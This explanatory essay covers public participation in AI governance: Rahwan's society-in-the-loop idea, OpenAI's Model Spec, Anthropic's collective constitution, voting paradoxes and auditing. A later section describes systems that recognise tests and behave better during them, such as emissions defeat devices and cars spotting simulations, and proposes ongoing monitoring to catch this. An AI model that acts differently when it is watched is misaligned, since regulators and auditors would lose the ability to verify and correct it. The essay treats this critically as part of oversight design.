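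*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared language models' answers with those of people in the European Social Survey. Averaged across models, the match was worst for Muslims, at 0.035 below the population's mean score, and it also tended to be lower for unemployed people. How well the answers matched those of the youngest and oldest respondents depended mainly on the model. A company that picks a chatbot for its staff or customers may therefore be choosing, probably without knowing it, whose views the chatbot reflects.

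A poor match between a chatbot's answers and a group's views isn't always a fault. If the group's view rests on a factual mistake, the chatbot should give the correct answer. The comparison is more informative on questions of value, where no survey answer is simply wrong.

A developer who lacks labellers from a group still has to ask its members what they think, because telling a model to answer as one of them is not a reliable substitute. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this instruction on ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite a text was, using datasets that record each labeller's sex, age, race and education. The instruction changed the models' ratings but did not reliably move them toward the group's real ratings. Elle similarly found that prompting reward models to favour a group's views was not enough to correct their biases.

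### Objections

#### Narrow systems have contested goals too

People can disagree sharply about what even a narrow system should do, although Rahwan's contrast suggests that they agree about the goals of such systems. A crisis line is narrow, since it serves one caller at a time and has an obvious purpose, but people can disagree about when it should send the police to someone who hasn't asked for them. A visit may save the caller's life, but it may also frighten the caller, end badly, or discourage other people from contacting the line.

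The right threshold for sending help depends on a value judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the ratio chosen at Cerebral, where a miss counted as 20 false alarms, the crisis line would send help at a risk of about 5 per cent. If a miss counts as only four false alarms, the threshold is 20 per cent. A caller whose risk is 10 per cent would get a police visit under the first policy but not the second, even though everyone agrees about the risk. A caller, a parent and a volunteer might well choose different ratios, but no patients took part in choosing Cerebral's.

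This objection undermines the way Rahwan divides systems, but it strengthens the main idea. A supervisor is not enough when the people affected disagree about the goal, even if the system is small. A helpline can't consult a whole society about its policy on the police, but it could consult former callers.

#### Breadth is a matter of degree

Rahwan says that society should be involved when the scope of a system's inputs and outputs is "very broad", without saying where that begins. Suppose a software setting causes one extra pedestrian death a year for every 100,000 cars. On average, that is one death every thousand years in a trial of 100 cars and ten a year in a fleet of a million. The tradeoff between passengers' and pedestrians' safety is the same in each car, and there is no particular number of cars at which it becomes a public question.

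A model's reach can also broaden without any change to the model itself. A hiring model has a fairly narrow reach when one employer uses it, but a much broader one when many do. It is therefore better to increase scrutiny as use grows than to classify each system as either broad or narrow. A public inquiry into a trial of 100 cars would be excessive, but a manufacturer could reasonably be required to publish the expected risks to passengers and pedestrians before selling a million.

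#### Governments may already supply the contract

Voters choose legislators, who pass laws on road safety, discrimination and privacy, and regulators fill in the details. One view is that this process already puts society in the loop, so a company only has to obey the law. Rahwan accepts much of this, describing modern societies as working this way "in theory" and calling for both government regulation and industry standards. The disagreement is mainly about whether existing institutions can govern algorithms in this way.

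Lawyers and regulators sometimes state a principle precisely enough for engineers to use. The four-fifths rule, for example, gives US employers a figure for deciding when a gap in hiring deserves scrutiny. More often, as Rahwan points out, lawyers and ethicists state principles that engineers can't turn into a design, and engineers can't describe a system's behaviour in terms that lawyers can judge. A law that requires cars to be "safe for all road users" would permit any of the three settings in the earlier table. To choose between them, regulators would have to measure deaths among passengers and pedestrians separately and say which balance they accept.

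Chatbots pose a further difficulty because people in many countries use the same one, and no legislature represents them all. Even so, elected bodies have a standing that no developer or panel of labellers has, because voters can remove them. The objection is a good reason to strengthen regulators before inventing new institutions, but it doesn't show that an operator is enough, since it also assigns the decision to someone else.

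#### Individual review is also a hearing

Settling a system's goals fairly doesn't remove the need to review individual cases. Suppose the public has approved every detail of a credit-scoring policy, and the system then refuses someone credit because a clerk typed the wrong age. That person needs somebody who will listen, explain the decision and correct it. Rahwan compares society in the loop to due process, the principle that people are entitled to fair procedures, such as a hearing, when someone in power makes a decision about them.

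A hearing has some value even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate overall. The applicant learns the reason for the refusal and can dispute it, which matters even to people who lose. But the hearing is a pretence unless the reviewer can change the result. Hearings also show where a policy needs attention, for instance if forty applicants in a month complain about the same rule.

Rahwan's summary, "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", is compatible with this point because it keeps the human in the loop. But hearings can't replace the social contract, because they help only people who know a decision has affected them. A pedestrian can't appeal against a small increase in the risk of being run over, and may never hear of the setting that caused it.

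### Who decides now

For chatbots, the developer mostly decides. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

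According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Developers building on the models can direct them within those boundaries, and users can do so within the limits that remain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains how flexible each kind of rule is, and the October version of the Spec keeps the same basic hierarchy.

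| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refuse to help make a bomb | Only OpenAI |
| Firm default | Be truthful and objective | A developer or user who says so explicitly |
| Weak default | Use a certain tone | A developer or user, even by implication |

In the March article, OpenAI argues that even a very clever model could not work out the right behaviour alone, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" when ethics and values are involved. Any employee can propose changes to the Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI also collects public feedback and says this has led to many changes.

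OpenAI says it doesn't want to rule on morality too broadly, so it leaves many choices to users. This works well for tone, where the user bears the consequences, but is harder to defend when other people do. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model stresses the need to justify the business ethically. Supplying the plan without comment is also a judgement about values, even if many people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't lecture its users. The people who might fall ill from the product had no part in that judgement.

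The October version moves a rule about side effects in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that users can now explicitly override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which previously only OpenAI could change. Side effects can fall on third parties, so a user who benefits from an action may now be able to relax a rule that protects someone else. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but its practical effect may be slight, because the Spec's hard limits on serious harm still apply and, according to an AI model's assessment that he reports, users could already do this.

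Mowshowitz also observes that few people would reject any of the five values but that the values often conflict, so the Spec has to make trade-offs. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what the model should do in a hard case. That is a serious weakness if the public is to judge the trade-offs, since people can agree on "minimise harm" and "facilitate human agency" but disagree completely about what to tell an adult who wants to do something dangerous.

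There is a reasonable case for letting developers decide some of these matters. Coyne argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks to people, which is a reason to let it decide questions of style. Leaving decisions with the company also keeps it clearly responsible for any harm, whereas a company that defers to labellers can blame them. Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the public on political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election or refuse to answer. They should also find out what the community considers offensive.

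Publishing the Spec is better than leaving such choices in unpublished labelling instructions, because outsiders can see the rules and object to them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, but OpenAI is free to ignore the answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so even a rule that everyone accepted might not describe what a chatbot does. Dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, and Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. But switching doesn't protect people affected by someone else's use of a chatbot.

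## Collecting the public's judgement and checking that it is followed

OpenAI asks the public to comment on its rulebook but decides alone what to do with the comments. The social contract that Rahwan proposes needs a process that connects people's judgements to what a system does. That takes six steps:

1. Choose who takes part.
2. Give them the information they need.
3. Ask for their judgements.
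4. Combine the judgements into one result.
5. Turn the result into rules or code that the system follows.
6. Monitor whether the system keeps to them.

Researchers, companies and local governments have tried all of these steps, but they have had far more practice with the first four than with the last two.

### Who takes part and what they know

On the Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan and colleagues opened in 2016, visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when it is about to crash. The site had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. Anyone could take part, and in 2018 the researchers reported that most users were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. More visitors can't correct such an imbalance. If 70 per cent of visitors are men, and 60 per cent of men but 40 per cent of women would spare the passengers, the site will show 54 per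 cent support however many people use it, compared with 50 per cent in a balanced sample.

Anthropic, the company that develops the chatbot Claude, took more care over its sample in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked members of the public to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the 1,002 participants matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it.

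They also accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, many participants had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. But the other 42 per cent had not, and a chatbot can affect people who have never heard of it, for example when an employer uses one to write their appraisals.

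The screening was a practical way to address Lippmann's worry about uninformed opinion. The alternative is to inform people before asking them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 at which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. They questioned experts, talked in small groups and received briefings that academics and civil-society groups had checked for balance. Participants were wary of agents that handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to them if the agents needed approval before completing an action. They could express this preference without knowing how to build an approval step.

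Whoever writes the briefings can still steer the result, and people's views may change during a forum because of the news. Control groups help with the second problem. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab polled 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado on Colorado's AI law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the lab compared the results against control groups.

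Informing people well takes a lot of their time, which limits how many can take part. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they put in more than 1,000 hours between them, or about 25 each. A random group of 40 will probably include someone from any large section of the county, but a minority that makes up 2 per cent of residents has a 45 per cent chance of being left out. If that minority is likely to bear most of the harm, the organisers should reserve places for its members.

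The form of the question also limits what the answers can settle. Participants in Anthropic's exercise voted on one statement at a time, so they could support both honesty and kindness without saying what a chatbot should do when the two conflict. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, so they had to choose between concrete answers. But they judged each case in isolation, and OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety.

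### Combining judgements that conflict

Even careful, well-informed judgements may not produce a clear decision. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, deliver donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Suppose 30 people connected with a charity like this have to decide whether to put first the nearest recipients, those in the poorest areas, or those that have waited longest since their last delivery. They rank the three options as follows.

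| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 volunteers | Nearest | Poorest | Longest wait |
| 9 recipients | Poorest | Longest wait | Nearest |
| 9 donors | Longest wait | Nearest | Poorest |

The volunteers and donors prefer "nearest" to "poorest" by 21 votes to 9, and "poorest" to "longest wait" by 21 to 9, but they prefer "longest wait" to "nearest" by 18 to 12. This is a *voting cycle*. Whichever priority the charity adopts, a majority would prefer another.

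The person who sets the order of the votes can then decide the outcome, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. If the charity first votes between "nearest" and "poorest", "longest wait" wins. If it starts with "poorest" against "longest wait", "nearest" wins, and if it starts with "longest wait" against "nearest", "poorest" wins. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, a large group would run into a cycle about 9 per cent of the time.

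The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any rankings people submit and always produces a group ranking without cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
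- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Designers therefore have to give up at least one of the conditions. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that WeBuildAI, a project with 412 Food Rescue, used the *Borda rule*. With three options, the rule gives two points for each first choice, one for each second choice and none for a third. In the example, "nearest" wins with 33 points, ahead of "poorest" with 30 and "longest wait" with 27. But if the charity drops "poorest", a losing option, "longest wait" beats "nearest" by 18 points to 12. The Borda rule breaks the third condition, so whoever chooses the options can influence which one wins.

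Another solution is to restrict the question. If the options lie on a single scale, such as how far a volunteer should have to drive, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal, majority voting can't produce a cycle, and the middle voter's choice beats every alternative. This approach is easy to defend, but many trade-offs involve more than one scale.

Anthropic's exercise collected votes instead of rankings. It used Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with one another's statements, or pass. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to separate yes-or-no votes, but two conflicting statements can both win, and the votes then don't determine which should take priority.

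### Protecting minorities from the vote

A voting rule can work without cycles and still let a majority place burdens on everyone else. Polis first groups participants by how they vote. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees:

score = *P*(agree in group A) × *P*(agree in group B)

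Suppose group A has 800 members, 90 per cent of whom agree with a statement, and group B has 200, of whom 20 per cent agree. Overall support is 76 per cent, but the score is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The cut-off for the public constitution was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent agreement to be included. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and had no independent reason for it.

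The formula protects a minority only if it shows up as a voting group. Suppose disabled people make up 5 per cent of each group and all of them reject a statement that 95 per cent of the other members accept. The statement still scores about 0.81 and passes. The formula also removes the most divisive questions instead of settling them. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, one rejected statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, which is the kind of disagreement a social contract is supposed to resolve.

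A budget is easier to divide between groups than a rule is. A self-driving car, for example, can't follow two groups' conflicting safety settings in the same crash. In the *method of equal shares*, each voter controls an equal part of a budget, and a project is funded if its supporters' shares can cover its cost. If 100 voters share £100,000, a minority of 40 can direct £40,000 to projects that the other 60 all dislike. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes an extension of this method in which a citizens' committee set some of the algorithm's parameters before it ran. Afterwards, every participant got a receipt showing how their share was spent.

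Some protections must not depend on a public vote. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to favour sparing the young over the old, but a German government ethics commission had already concluded in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Knowing about this preference is useful to regulators, because the public may object to a rule it dislikes. But the preference isn't a sufficient reason to program cars to follow it, just as a popular vote wouldn't justify denying old people a hearing in court.

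### What the trials changed

The main trials differ greatly in how much effect they had.

| Trial | Who took part | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Visitors to a website | A prototype decision system |
| WeBuildAI | A few dozen people connected with 412 Food Rescue | An algorithm for allocating donations, tested on past cases |
| Public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | An experimental model, and one principle in Claude 3 |
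| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Komitee Equal Shares, 2025 | A citizens' committee | Which projects received money |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in two countries | A record of opinions |
| Snohomish County assembly | 40 residents | 35 recommendations |

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a model of each person's preferences. The system combines these models to decide dilemmas that no visitor has seen. The paper presents it as a proof of concept for cases in which a car has no better option left.

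WeBuildAI applied a similar approach to a real service. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and employees compared imaginary recipients that differed in distance, poverty and other respects. Software then built a model of each participant's preferences and used the models' predictions as votes on where each donation should go. Lee and colleagues, who ran the project, reported in 2019 that participants felt their models represented them and that the algorithm would have distributed donations more fairly. They tested the algorithm on past donations, so the results don't show how recipients fare when it is in use. The project also had a great advantage over a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because it involved only four groups and a few dozen people could cover them all.

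#### Anthropic's public constitution

Participants in Anthropic's exercise submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275. The researchers then merged similar ideas and reworded each principle as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." During training, a model compared pairs of replies and picked the one that better fitted a principle, so the principles partly replaced the usual preference labels.

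About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on mathematics and language tests, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

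This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because nobody directly measured how well it followed the principles. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles may have had little bearing on those prompts.

The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on understanding and accommodating people with disabilities, and that this reduced stereotype bias. Anthropic had already published most of the other principles. In January 2026 the company issued a new and far more detailed document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges Anthropic colleagues and external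 reviewers and lists several Claude models among the contributors.

#### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI compared its participants' rankings of replies with those of a language model that ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. It didn't ask participants to read the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. If the figure counts pairs of replies put in the same order, random rankings would score 50 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preferences in earlier training, so some of the agreement may not come from the Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would show how much.

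Researchers and a language model then looked for patterns in the disagreements and used them to propose changes, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Some of its reasons were sensible, since a person judging one political message can't see the risk of a million of them. However, OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It also says it is less likely to accept changes to its higher-level rules, so the public had least influence over the rules that users can't override.

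#### The newest trials

The results published in 2026 are mostly records of opinion. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which the company updated in March, says that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent and preferred that it ask about their cultural norms rather than guess them from their location. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part, but Meta names no product it changed as a result. Stanford's lab planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

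The Snohomish assembly produced more specific advice, approving 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Their value depends on what the county does with them, and New America's account of the assembly doesn't report any decisions by the county.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people across the United States. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. The large sample makes the national figures very precise, but respondents answered set questions without deliberating, and nobody is required to act on their answers.

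Anthropic has also held talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes an experiment that grew out of one session. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved much less in several internal tests. The company doesn't yet know whether the reminder or the pause to use the tool made the difference. This kind of consultation can produce ideas that a survey would miss, but Anthropic chooses the guests and decides which ideas to test.

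### Judging a system by what it does

A public decision has little value if nobody can tell whether the system follows it. Rahwan argues that publishing the source code wouldn't be enough, because discrimination often arises from the interaction between a learning algorithm and its data. Auditors should instead judge the system by its behaviour, as people judge one another. They could send a hiring system applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail, or test a car's software in simulated traffic to see whether it shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians.

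Outsiders can sometimes do this without the company's help. Rahwan cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that web searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Other researchers have used browser plug-ins to check what advertising platforms tell their customers.

Developers also run their own tests. OpenAI has a set of difficult prompts for measuring how well its models follow its Model Spec, and reported in early 2025 that the models had improved significantly since the previous May. Such tests are useful, but the company that wrote the rules also chooses the prompts and marks the answers. Anthropic says it is giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. That should let evaluators find problems that outsiders can't see, although Anthropic can presumably withdraw the access.

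Some cities publish an *algorithm register*, a list of the automated systems they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups used one to examine a system that puts city policy into practice. Outsiders can use a register to find out which systems exist and whom to ask about them, but the manager responsible for a system supplies much of the information about it, so auditors still need to test what the system does.

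#### Systems that behave differently when tested

Rahwan warns that a system may detect a test and behave better than usual. Volkswagen's "defeat devices" did this, using software that let cars pass official emissions tests and then disabled the emissions controls on the road. A self-driving car might recognise a simulation because simulations contain far more ethical dilemmas than real traffic. A learning system could start behaving differently in tests without anyone intending it, if it learns to tell test cases from ordinary ones.

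Comparing test results with real use can expose the problem. Suppose monitors find that a fleet of cars breaks a safety rule in one of every 1,000 situations the rule covers. A test with 10,000 representative situations should produce about ten violations, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. If the fleet passed such a test with no violations, either the test situations were unlike real ones or the cars behaved differently during the test. Auditors can investigate by replaying real situations in the simulator.

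For this reason, Rahwan wants continuous monitoring in real conditions as well as a test before approval. Part of this monitoring could be automatic. Amitai and Oren Etzioni have proposed *oversight programs* that monitor other programs in operation, and Rahwan imagines one that raises an alarm when the bias of a news filter exceeds a set level. People would still have to check that the oversight program works.

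Monitoring also needs enough cases. In the earlier example of a million self-driving cars, 20 pedestrians a year died under the intermediate setting and 40 under the one that favoured passengers. A regulator could tell the two settings apart within a year. With 10,000 cars, the expected deaths fall to 0.2 and 0.4 a year, so the regulator would have to rely on near misses and simulations, and would be more easily misled by a system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

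### Consultation without power

People can take part in a process without gaining any control over the result. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. On this view, the crowd workers who labelled ImageNet participated extensively but had almost no say in its purpose.

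In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) see real promise in participation but raise a similar concern that organisations may co-opt it or confuse it with other activities. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County shows how this can happen. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's official account of its meetings with "key external stakeholders", who were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. By 2019, researchers had documented concerns among affected families, but no official document shows that the county considered these concerns, even to reject them. The tool had been in use since 2016, so that research came too late for the original design, but the county could have used it in later revisions.

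A parent may care most about how it feels to have old records used against the family, while professionals care more about accuracy. If only professionals attend the meeting, the parent's concern may not come up. Advocacy groups may still represent families well, and some parents under investigation might not want to attend.

Consultation can be useful even when it binds nobody, because developers learn about problems they had overlooked. The disability principle in Claude 3 is a modest example. But asking people for their views doesn't mean they have consented to what developers do. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns of "participation fatigue" when consultations have no tangible outcome, and people who have given up on a process are hard to bring back.

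An organisation can give participants some power without handing over every decision. Before it sees the results, it can commit to adopting any proposal that passes a stated threshold, or to publishing its reasons for refusing. It can ask participants whether the final wording matches what they meant, and pay an auditor they help choose. None of the trials by AI companies went this far. A Lawfare article objects that a handful of employees still shape the most advanced systems through "internal, opaque, and unsettled processes", although it says the public could contest published AI constitutions.

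Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes moving the process out of the companies and into a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly's briefings and agendas from the companies' influence, but it would also leave the assembly unable to enforce its decisions unless governments agreed to be bound by them or public pressure was strong enough.

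People affected by a system can also organise without an invitation. Birhane and colleagues give the example of Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk support one another and review the employers who post tasks. Workers could use it to warn each other about employers who rejected their labels unfairly.
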